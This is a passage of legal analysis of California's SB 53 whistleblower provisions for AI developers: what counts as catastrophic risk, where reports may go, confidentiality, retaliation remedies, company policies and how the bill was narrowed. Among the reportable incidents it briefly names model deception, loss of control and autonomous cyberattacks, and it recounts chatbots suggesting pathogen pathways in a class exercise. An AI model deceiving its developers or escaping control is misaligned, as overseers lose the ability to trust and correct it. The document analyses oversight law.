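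The July definition counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would very likely have allowed the deaths from all 20 attacks to be added together if one group had carried them out as a campaign. The enacted law does not define "incident", so an employee could still argue that closely linked attacks are one event, particularly if they happen on the same day, though the argument gets weaker as the attacks spread out.

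#### The kinds of conduct

The list of conduct excludes some dangers no matter how many people they threaten. Suppose criminals use a model to write malicious software, direct each step themselves, and shut down a power grid, killing 500 people. The definition does not cover this cyberattack because humans supervised it. The July version of the bill would have covered it, because that version included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". For weapons of mass destruction, expert-level help from the model is enough, even if humans direct the work.

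It is harder to tell whether the exclusion applies when a criminal gives a model one instruction and then leaves it to run the whole attack. The Institute for Law & AI read the law as excluding any attack that a human directs the model to carry out. The statutory test, however, is whether a human meaningfully oversaw, intervened in or supervised the conduct, and someone who only started it arguably did none of these things. On that reading, the exclusion matters less as models become able to do more of an attack alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that frontier models can autonomously identify exploitable vulnerabilities and can write the code for malware.

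Other dangers fit none of the categories. A model that gave lethal medical advice to thousands of users would not be helping to build a weapon, evading control, or obviously committing one of the listed crimes. To be protected, an employee who warned the state about it would have to find a violation of some law.

### The exclusions

Three kinds of risk do not count as catastrophic even if they meet the rest of the definition. The July definition had none of these exemptions, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed exemptions among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

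The first exclusion covers information that a model gives out if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This follows the Working Group's advice that lawmakers concentrate on the risk foundation models add beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. For example, a model that repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook adds very little risk.

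The test is whether the public information is in a "substantially similar form". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to explore how to create a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pathogens, explained in detail how to make them, and named DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. A company could argue that each of these facts was already public, and an employee could answer that nobody had published them together as usable instructions. The committee's comparison of models with search engines supports the employee, because the committee stressed a model's ability to combine scattered information and guide a user through it.

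The second exclusion covers risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Winshell concluded in the San Francisco Public Press that whistleblowers have no protection if federal agencies accidentally kill people with an out-of-control AI system. He noted that the Department of Defense had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. His concern is reasonable, but he states it too broadly. An employee cannot report a danger as a catastrophic risk if it comes from an agency's lawful use of a model. But if the danger comes from a defect that the developer introduced in training, she can argue that it arises from the developer's work, especially if the same defect threatens other customers. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity.

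Another federal provision, which Winshell did not mention, could override an employee's right to report violations as well as dangers. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract barred the developer's staff from giving test results to state officials, the company might argue that the contract overrides their right to report those results.

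The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This changes little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It mostly reassures developers that they are not answerable for harm in which their model played a trivial part.

### What the equity clause does

Under a separate section, a loss in the value of equity (shares or other ownership in a company) does not count as damage to or loss of property. This mainly affects the $1 billion threshold. If an unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack that does $300 million of damage to a company's equipment and reduces its stock market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts. Without this clause, almost any serious failure at a very large company might have qualified as a catastrophe, because even a small percentage fall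 in its share price can erase more than $1 billion in value.

Winshell read the clause differently. In the San Francisco Public Press, he discussed it alongside companies' threats to take back departing employees' equity, and wrote that a fall in the share price after a disclosure is not a "loss of property" that the whistleblower could sue to recover. But that phrase appears in the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, not in the provisions on what a whistleblower can win in court. The California Legislature also put an identical clause in the chapter on developers' duties, under which only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the clause among the limits on the definition of catastrophic risk. The clause does not affect whether a company may punish a worker by taking her shares.

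### What changed between July and September

The late amendments changed both grounds, mostly by narrowing them. The table compares the July text, as described in the Assembly committee's analysis, with the enacted law.

| | July 2025 | Enacted | Effect on what employees may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Wider |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | Narrower |
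| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| The danger ground | The developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk | They pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from such a risk | Narrower |
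| Excluded risks | None listed | Public information, lawful federal activity, harm without a material contribution by the model | Narrower |
| Falls in share value | Not addressed | Do not count as property loss | Narrower |
| Theft of weights that developers must report | Any | Only if it results in death or injury | Narrower |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or injury | Narrower |
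| Deception by a model that developers must report | Any, outside a test designed to provoke it | Only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Narrower |
| The developer's own safety framework | Must write, implement and publish it | Must also "comply with" it | Clearer, perhaps wider |

Winshell's article does not mention that the casualty threshold was halved. Suppose an unsupervised model could attack a hospital's systems and kill 80 patients. In July this danger was too small to report unless it also threatened more than $1 billion in damage, but now the number of deaths is enough. The change also helps an employee who is unsure of the scale, because she now needs reason to believe that at least 51 people are at risk, rather than 101.

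The threshold did not change in the final three days, the period Winshell concentrated on. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already given it as 50 in its analysis of the 2 September text. The "specific and substantial danger" wording was probably added in those three days. It appears in the committee's analysis of the 5 September text, whereas the earlier analysis described what could be reported only as activities that "pose a critical risk". The bill had already dropped the term "critical risk", so the earlier analysis was partly out of date and is weaker evidence of when the wording changed than a copy of the bill would be.

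Overall, the amendments narrowed the range of dangers that may be reported. Halving the threshold added dangers to between 51 and 100 people, but the amendments also removed assisted cyberattacks of any size. The new wording is harder to assess because SB 53 defines neither "specific" nor "substantial". Presumably, a general complaint that a company is moving too fast is not "specific", but a report that identifies a model and its dangerous ability is. The wording may make little difference to a researcher who has test results. It matters more to someone who believes that a company's safety culture will eventually cause a disaster but cannot say how.

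### The crystal ball objection

Rosenberg told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". In her view, a worker would have to be confident of proving that a particular risk would cause at least a certain amount of damage. Her objection assumes that employees may report dangers before any harm occurs, which is hard to reconcile with the article's table. But it raises a better question than the table does about how sure the employee has to be.

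SB 53 requires an employee to have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, which is much less than proof. The Institute for Law & AI considered this standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. The employee does not have to predict that a catastrophe will happen. If she has good evidence of a 5% chance that a model will help somebody release a pathogen that kills thousands, that risk could well be material even if the catastrophe never happens.

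The developer may have already done some of the estimating for the employee. A large developer's framework must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If the company's tests show that a model has passed such a threshold, and the company releases it without the safeguards it promised, the employee has strong evidence of a danger and probably also a violation to report. She would have to do more of the estimating herself if the company set its thresholds very high or never ran the test.

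The objection is stronger for mid-sized dangers. Anyone who reasonably fears an engineered pandemic can assume that more than 50 people would suffer, but an employee who thinks a model could disrupt a city's water treatment may not know whether it would injure 10 people or 500. The Institute for Law & AI called catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and worried that it would discourage people from coming forward, because the risks of AI are new and hard to quantify. The employee must judge the risk before she reports, and a court may not rule on it until after she has lost her job.

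The standard should protect a whistleblower who reasonably overestimates the number of likely victims. It is less clear that it would protect her if she wrongly believed that a human-directed cyberattack counted as a catastrophic risk, because her information would be accurate and her mistake would be about the statute.

The problem of estimating scale predates the late amendments. The July text used the same reasonable-cause standard and required the employee to judge whether more than 100 people were at risk. Protecting warnings of serious danger in general, with no casualty figure, would have removed most of the difficulty, but it would also have added to the business groups' complaint that the terms were too subjective.

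## Where a report may go and what the law does about retaliation

A covered employee who reports a danger or violation under SB 53 has to take it to one of four kinds of recipient: a federal authority, the Attorney General, a manager or anyone else who has authority over her, or a fellow covered employee whose job allows him to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee may start with any of them and doesn't have to tell the company before going outside it.

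A researcher's tests at a large developer might show that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If her managers intend to release it anyway, SB 53 protects her whichever of the four recipients she tells, even if no law or company promise forbids the release. Her choice of recipient affects who looks into the danger and who learns her name.

### The Attorney General and the state hotline

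California's Attorney General runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers in every industry. Under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the hotline takes calls about possible violations of law and about companies that breach their duties to shareholders, investors or employees. Because those categories don't cover dangers that involve no violation of law, SB 53 has a clause that lets covered employees report such dangers to the hotline too.

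The Attorney General must refer the researcher's call to the "appropriate government authority" for review and possible investigation, but it is not obvious which authority that would be. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass the researcher's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a suitable state agency, but it doesn't require anyone to investigate or to tell the researcher the outcome. Her report would carry more weight if the company had also skipped a test promised in its safety framework, because the Attorney General can sue over that.

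The Attorney General's office also needs people who can judge such a report. Ganz and Koch wrote in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. They also cited a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded to support AI insiders. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the unanimity may reflect a very small sample.

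Luskin was unsure whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the US Attorney General. This probably matters little, since a report to either should qualify. The hotline belongs to the state office, and the US Attorney General is a federal authority.

Sending the report to the Office of Emergency Services would be a worse mistake. The office is not one of the recipients SB 53 lists, although it may look like one because it receives the companies' own incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI noted that employees may report violations to the office under Section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. But SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells the office, or a local police force or health department, about a danger that breaks no law. The European Union's AI Office is not on SB 53's list either, although Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might turn to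 it, as it had just opened a whistleblowing channel.

### Federal authorities, and perhaps Congress

SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority" or name any agency. The phrase easily covers a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, so the researcher could report to whichever seemed most likely to understand chemical weapons.

Both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubted whether "federal authority" covers members of Congress. It may, because Congress is a federal body with power to investigate, and courts must interpret the act liberally. But "authority" often means an agency that can act on a report, and the drafters could have named lawmakers, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, does. A congressional committee investigating AI companies seems to have a better claim to be a federal authority than a single senator does.

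An employee who wants to tell Congress about a violation has stronger protection. Section 1102.5 also protects people who give information to, or testify before, a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, which probably includes a congressional hearing. An employee would therefore probably be protected if she testified there that her company had lied about its safety framework. The researcher who wants to report a danger that breaks no law would have to rely on the undefined phrase in SB 53.

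### Managers and colleagues

The researcher is also protected if she tells only her boss. By contrast, the US Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and never to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as AIWI noted in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

AIWI also warned that telling the company may be the riskier choice, citing research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't establish how risky internal reporting is, because most people try it first and would make up most retaliation cases even if it were no riskier than going to a regulator. According to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*, about three-quarters of recipients of awards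 from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first raised the matter inside their organisations.

Covered employees' job is to assess or manage risk, so many will raise a danger with a manager in a routine meeting or test report. SB 53 doesn't exclude disclosures from protection because they are part of the job, and it doesn't require a formal complaint. But a manager who receives such a disclosure has no duty under the act to investigate it, answer it or pass it on.

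A colleague outside the researcher's chain of command is a valid recipient only if he is a covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Under Section 1102.5, any employee with that authority qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI saw an advantage in SB 53's narrower rule because it encourages employees to approach the people best placed to assess a risk. However, a personnel officer or company lawyer who normally receives complaints may have no responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, so the researcher might not be protected if she told only that person. A compliance officer who reviews safety concerns is more likely to be covered, since reviewing them is arguably part of managing the risk.

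### Journalists and the public

SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to the press, posts her evidence online or shows it to an outside scientist. The Institute for Law & AI noted that this holds even when the danger is imminent. If she tells the Attorney General and nothing happens, she can report to a federal agency, but she has no protected way to warn the people at risk.

| Recipient | A danger that breaks no law, reported by a covered employee (SB 53) | A violation of law, reported by any employee (Section 1102.5) |
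|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| Office of Emergency Services, or a local agency | Not protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Uncertain | Uncertain, but stronger for testimony at a hearing |
| Manager | Protected | Protected |
| Colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Protected only if the colleague is a covered employee | Protected |
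| Journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

The press could reasonably be excluded because a report on how a model helps make a nerve agent could be dangerous if it became public, and because companies have legitimate secrets. These reasons are weaker grounds for excluding all public warnings, since an employee can say that a company ignored a failed safety test without publishing instructions for making the nerve agent.

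### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. If the researcher uses it, the company must update her every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. The company therefore needs a way to send her messages without knowing who she is.

The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The Institute for Law & AI considered this the channel's most important feature, because it gives the board an accurate picture of employees' concerns and a way to check how managers handle them.

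If the researcher has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share her report with that person, but the exception doesn't forbid it from doing so. SB 53 also has no rule against the accused person running the investigation, even if that person is the head of her own team.

The act doesn't define a "reasonable" process and sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Institute for Law & AI worried that employees would avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive they might want to report. The National Whistleblower Center, quoted by AIWI, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially when a legal department handles reports.

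The channel is also open to some people whom SB 53 doesn't protect from retaliation. A covered employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger or violation, but as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. For example, a junior analyst who sincerely but carelessly misreads a test result is entitled to report it through the channel, but if the company works out who she is and demotes her, she may have no claim under SB 53.

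Employees who are not covered may also be protected if they use the channel. The Institute for Law & AI reasoned that Section 1102.5 protects anyone who reports a violation through the channel, because the reports go to people with authority to investigate. But SB 53 only requires companies to open the channel to covered employees.

An early draft of SB 53 already required developers to tell employees about their protections and to set up a channel for anonymous internal reporting, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Later amendments kept both requirements but applied them to a smaller group of employees.

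### What the companies have published

SB 53 requires a developer to run an internal reporting process and tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require the developer to publish its internal reporting policy.

OpenAI has released the most about how its staff can report concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. OpenAI invites them to report any good-faith concern that its AI could harm customers, third parties or society, with no minimum number of victims. They can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", which lets the compliance team exchange messages with them without learning who they are. The policy also states that staff may go to outside authorities without informing the company first, and it mentions Congress, SB 53 and the Attorney General's hotline. It treats leaks to the media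 as misconduct.

Under OpenAI's policy, a contractor can raise more kinds of danger than SB 53 allows a covered employee to report, but she may not be able to enforce the company's promise. AIWI warned that internal policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they expressly say so, and that standard American employment terms usually leave the employer free to dismiss people.

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company its criticisms. In a preliminary review of the new version, AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It also listed four SB 53 duties that OpenAI doesn't explicitly commit to in the policy: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, regular notice of employees' rights, and separate handling of complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, so the omissions don't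 show that it is breaking the law. AIWI overstated the notice duty by treating its two alternatives, a permanent display and a yearly letter, as if both were required.

The omission of monthly updates may matter more than AIWI suggested. OpenAI's policy provides for an update within 30 days, but only in its procedure for misconduct. Safety concerns follow a different procedure, which the policy says is not a formal investigation. Its purpose is to check whether the right people are making a decision with enough information, and the compliance team promises anonymous reporters only that it will tell them when the review has ended. The researcher's warning about nerve agents would naturally go through this second procedure. If the review lasted three months, OpenAI could follow its own policy and still fail to send her the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

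AIWI inferred from the policy's open access that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered employees. That reading is generous, because contractors can also use the channel and they cannot be covered employees under SB 53. OpenAI may have just decided to offer one channel to everyone.

Anthropic has published part of its policy. According to AIWI, this part explains how people can use an outside firm's software to anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. Those who may use it seem to include research partners and organisations that test models. Unpublished policies cover other breaches of law and misconduct. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. SB 53 also requires that covered employees be able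 to report catastrophic dangers anonymously even when the company has complied with its framework. The published part of Anthropic's policy doesn't show whether they can.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Less complete information about them comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety:

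- **Google DeepMind** relies on Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and bans retaliation for both employees and the extended workforce. As Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded in November, Google also described its investigation procedures and confidentiality rules in answer to a survey.
- **Meta** refers to a whistleblowing policy in its code of conduct and has an integrity line, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the July edition.
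- **xAI** said that it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees, in a reply printed in Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025).

A good policy may do little if the company punishes critics anyway. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but "undermined" by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI, which did not return the survey, an F. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and they cover each company's record as well as its documents. This may help explain why OpenAI, which has the fullest public policy, did not come first.

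Employees also have to know that a channel exists. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), none of the eight companies scored points for comprehensive staff training or for independent certification of its reporting system. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's system. SB 53's notice requirement should help, but only for covered employees.

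### How secret a report stays

During the initial review of a hotline call, section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General or the agency that receives the referral to "hold in confidence" what the caller disclosed, including the identities of the caller and her employer. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the outside channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality, which is wrong about this stage of a hotline call. Luskin also overlooked the rule when she wrote that the only mention of confidentiality for covered employees concerns the Attorney General's annual report.

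SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law, so journalists, rival companies and employers can't use a records request to obtain them. The Attorney General's annual report must also leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

The institute's criticism is mostly right about what happens after the initial review. The hotline statute doesn't define "initial review" or require confidentiality once that review ends. When the Attorney General sends a report to the Legislature or another part of government, SB 53 requires the office to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but it doesn't list the employee's identity. An exemption from public records requests also doesn't stop officials from discussing a report with the company while they investigate.

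The employee's confidentiality also depends on how she reports. The duty of confidence applies to calls to the hotline, so it may not cover a letter sent to one of the Attorney General's lawyers. It does not apply to a report made directly to a federal authority, whose own rules would govern how her name is handled. The hotline statute does not require a caller to identify herself, but an official who cannot reach her again will find it harder to check a technical claim.

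An employee who calls the hotline can therefore expect the state to keep her name secret at first and to refuse requests from the public for her report afterwards, but she has no guarantee of lasting secrecy.

### Proving retaliation

If the company punishes her, the researcher can sue. SB 53 divides the burden of proof between her and the company in two stages.

The whistleblower must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her protected report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her. It doesn't have to be the only reason or even the main one. (The text refers to an activity "proscribed" by the section, but the section proscribes retaliation, so the phrase makes sense only if it means the protected report.) The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate,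 independent reasons even if she had not made the report.

Suppose the researcher calls the Attorney General in March and loses her job in April, when the company lays off 40 people. She produces a message in which her manager complains about her call and suggests adding her to the layoff list, which is probably enough for the first stage. The company replies that it was closing her project anyway. If the judge thinks there is a 65% chance that she would have lost her job regardless, the company would win under the ordinary standard of proof. Under SB 53 it would probably lose, because 65% is unlikely to meet the "clear and convincing" standard. The company would have a much better defence if it could produce a layoff list from February with her name on it.

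The second stage helps the researcher because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But she still has to prove that she was a covered employee, that she had reasonable cause for her belief and that she told a permitted recipient. If she reported anonymously, she may also have to prove that the company had identified or suspected her, because otherwise the report could hardly have been its reason for punishing her.

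The Institute for Law & AI noted that the Labor Code already shifts the burden of proof in the same way for employees who report legal violations. SB 53 extends this rule to covered employees who report dangers that involve no legal violation.

### Injunctions, fees and damages

A lawsuit can take years, and the researcher may need her job back sooner. She can ask a court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, which is easier than proving her whole case. In deciding whether temporary relief is just, the court must also consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights.

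The order stays in force even if the company appeals. Otherwise, a rich developer could use an appeal to keep the employee out of her job until the case no longer mattered to her. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim.

An injunction protects the employee but may not address the danger she reported. A court could order the company to reinstate the researcher or to stop enforcing a contract that silences her. The whistleblower section gives her no right to an order that stops the company from releasing the model.

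If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees, but it doesn't have to. The possibility of a fee award should make it easier for her to find a lawyer. The section has no matching provision for a developer that wins, so it doesn't make her liable for the company's legal fees if she loses.

It is less clear what other money she could recover. The Institute for Law & AI assumed that a whistleblower who won would be entitled to damages. Luskin objected that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages, and predicted further litigation over them. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the law protects salary and benefits, but the whistleblower chapter mentions neither.

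This uncertainty matters mainly for reports of dangers that break no law. An employee who reported a violation can also use Section 1102.5. According to a California Department of Industrial Relations notice to workers, an employer may have to reinstate her under that section and pay lost wages and civil penalties. SB 53 lets her combine remedies from different laws. A researcher who reported a danger that broke no law has to rely more on SB 53. She can argue for damages because its whistleblower section is plainly written on the assumption that employees can bring and win civil actions, but she might be the first person to test that argument.

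Luskin found two other gaps. SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for suing, so an employee has to find the deadline in other California law. It also permits arbitration agreements, so a company may be able to send a dispute to a private arbitrator if the employee agreed to arbitration when she was hired.

### What retaliation costs the company

SB 53 punishes companies much more harshly for breaking its safety rules than for retaliating. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies when a large developer violates the rules on documents, public statements, incident reports or its safety framework, but not when it retaliates. Readers could easily miss this distinction in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary that mentions the penalty and employees' retaliation suits in the same sentence.

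Section 1102.5 sets the civil penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation. The Institute for Law & AI called this meagre and thought it would not deter a large frontier developer. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for that category, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million. The same company takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so this larger fine might not deter the richest companies much either.

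Even the $10,000 penalty may not apply to the researcher's case. That penalty is for breaches of Section 1102.5, which covers reports of violations, and SB 53 sets no penalty of its own for retaliating against someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The institute treated the $10,000 penalty as the general one for whistleblower cases and did not discuss this problem.

The employee's own lawsuit is therefore probably the greater deterrent. For a well-paid researcher, a few months of lost wages could exceed $10,000, and the company might also have to pay her lawyers and take her back. But a worker who has just lost her income may not want to sue.

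Retaliation could expose a large developer to the larger penalty if its published safety framework promises not to retaliate. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so punishing a whistleblower would arguably violate it, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million. This could apply to Anthropic. Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that the company's safety framework included a voluntary commitment on whistleblowing, though the risk depends on whether the framework it now publishes under SB 53 still contains one. Other companies could avoid the risk by leaving such promises out.

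### Evidence of use since January 2026

Most reports under SB 53 leave no public trace. The public records exemption covers reports to the Attorney General, and companies don't have to disclose how many reports they receive internally. In its undated ratings, AIWI found that none of the six companies it assessed published information on the outcomes of its whistleblowing system. A retaliation lawsuit would be easier to see, but it would reveal a report only if the company had allegedly punished the employee and the employee had decided to sue.

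From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will provide the first official figures, but it doesn't have to include reports that employees made only to managers, internal channels or federal authorities, or violations reported by employees who are not covered.

The summary may also be short. If only three people have reported, the Attorney General may be unable to describe their concerns without helping a company identify the people who reported. A low number of reports would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that the developers had few serious problems, that they dealt with them internally, or that employees didn't know about the hotline or didn't trust it.

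## How and why the text was narrowed before passage

Most of the changes that narrowed SB 53's whistleblower section came in one set of amendments, which the Assembly adopted on 5 September 2025, eight days before the bill's final passage. Committee staff attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns, and Wiener's office acknowledged talking with companies and the governor's office. But neither said who had wanted the new protection to cover only safety staff.

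### Support in the Legislature until August

SB 53 originally had two subjects. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI developers and to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it on 28 May by 37 votes to none. It then went to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which is responsible for whistleblower law. The committee's *Agenda* (2025) for 1 July lists the bill as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", and the committee approved it by 12 votes to none.

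Amendments expanded the bill in July. The 8 July version required large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and on 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee added yearly outside audits. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee acted despite renewed industry objections and that more negotiations would follow.

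According to LegiScan, a bill that protected every employee of a developer drew no opposing votes until 29 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 1. But Wiener also needed the signature of Newsom, who had vetoed his last AI bill.

### Two sets of amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee examines what bills would cost the state. On 20 August it placed SB 53 in its suspense file, a holding list. The San Francisco Public Press explained just after Newsom signed the law that the committee decides in private which of these bills go to the full Assembly. When SB 53 entered the file, committee staff described it as protecting people who interact with large developers, "including employees and contractors, among others".

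The committee released the bill on 29 August with amendments, which appeared in print on 2 September. The Assembly amended it again on 5 September. Staff summaries indicate which changes came when:

| | July | 2 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected workers | Employees, contractors and others | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
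| Deaths or serious injuries that make a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $100 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | Not mentioned | Removed |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

The 2 September column is the least certain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reused much of its July summary to describe that version. Staff updated the revenue and casualty figures and dropped the sentence about audits, but they kept a sentence about whistleblower protections for "employees and contractors". They may have forgotten to change it. In the same document, they also attributed to SB 53 a rule for operators of computing clusters, apparently left over from SB 1047. However,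 the whistleblower sentence is consistent with Winshell's annotated copy of the bill, which places the narrowing between 2 and 5 September.

The lower casualty threshold can be traced fairly clearly to a hearing. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told Wiener there that 100 deaths "seems like a lot" and suggested continuing the conversation. But the newspaper wrote that nobody in the Capitol had taken credit for a group of late edits that included the limit on whistleblowers.

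Cost probably doesn't explain that limit. In August, Assembly Appropriations Committee staff expected enforcement of the whistleblower provisions to cost the state's Labor Commissioner an "unknown but potentially significant" amount. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later floor analysis, written after the bill had been narrowed, described the cost in the same words, and nobody seems to have calculated a saving from protecting fewer people.

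### The hearing of 11 September

The floor amendments were so substantial that the bill had to go back to committee. The Assembly sent it only to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, although the Judiciary Committee had also examined it in the summer. In its September analysis, the privacy committee acknowledged that the whistleblower section fell within the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction, and wrote that the Judiciary Committee had "thoroughly analyzed" it. But the Judiciary Committee never formally reviewed the wording that became law, although four of its 12 members also sat on the privacy committee. Open States, a website that tracks legislation, dates the Judiciary Committee's analysis to 28 June, ten weeks before the final amendments, and LegiScan records no second hearing there.

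The privacy committee also had little time to discuss the subject. Each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener listed many of the recent changes, including the higher revenue threshold, the $1 million penalty and the confidential treatment of companies' internal risk assessments. The only feature of the whistleblower protections he included was that they also applied to smaller models.

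Nobody at the hearing mentioned the removal of contractors or the limit on employees. Bauer-Kahan praised the protection for reporting "a specific and substantial danger" and said she believed it had been in the bill since the beginning. The bill had always included some protection for reporting dangers, but that wording was new since July. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

Legislators had written notice that the bill no longer protected contractors, but the summaries prepared for the final votes made it hard to see the limit on which employees it protected. The Assembly floor analysis, by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, still described the bill as protecting "an employee" who reports a "critical risk", a term the bill no longer used. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses did not mention whistleblowers in its summary of the Assembly's amendments.

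The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes on 13 September. That morning, Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) reported that the bill would protect "workers and contractors at AI developers", although contractors had been removed. If a specialist news service missed that change, some legislators may well have missed the less prominent limit on which employees were covered.

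### What the business groups wanted

The strongest evidence of motive is the 11 September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which introduces a list of 13 changes with the words "To address opposition concerns". The list includes the removal of contractors, the tighter definitions and the new harm tests for critical safety incidents. It does not include the limit on which employees are protected, but it covers only some of the changes, so the same explanation may apply. Staff wrote the analysis within a week of the amendments, for a committee that had to vote on them, and did not link any change to a particular opponent.

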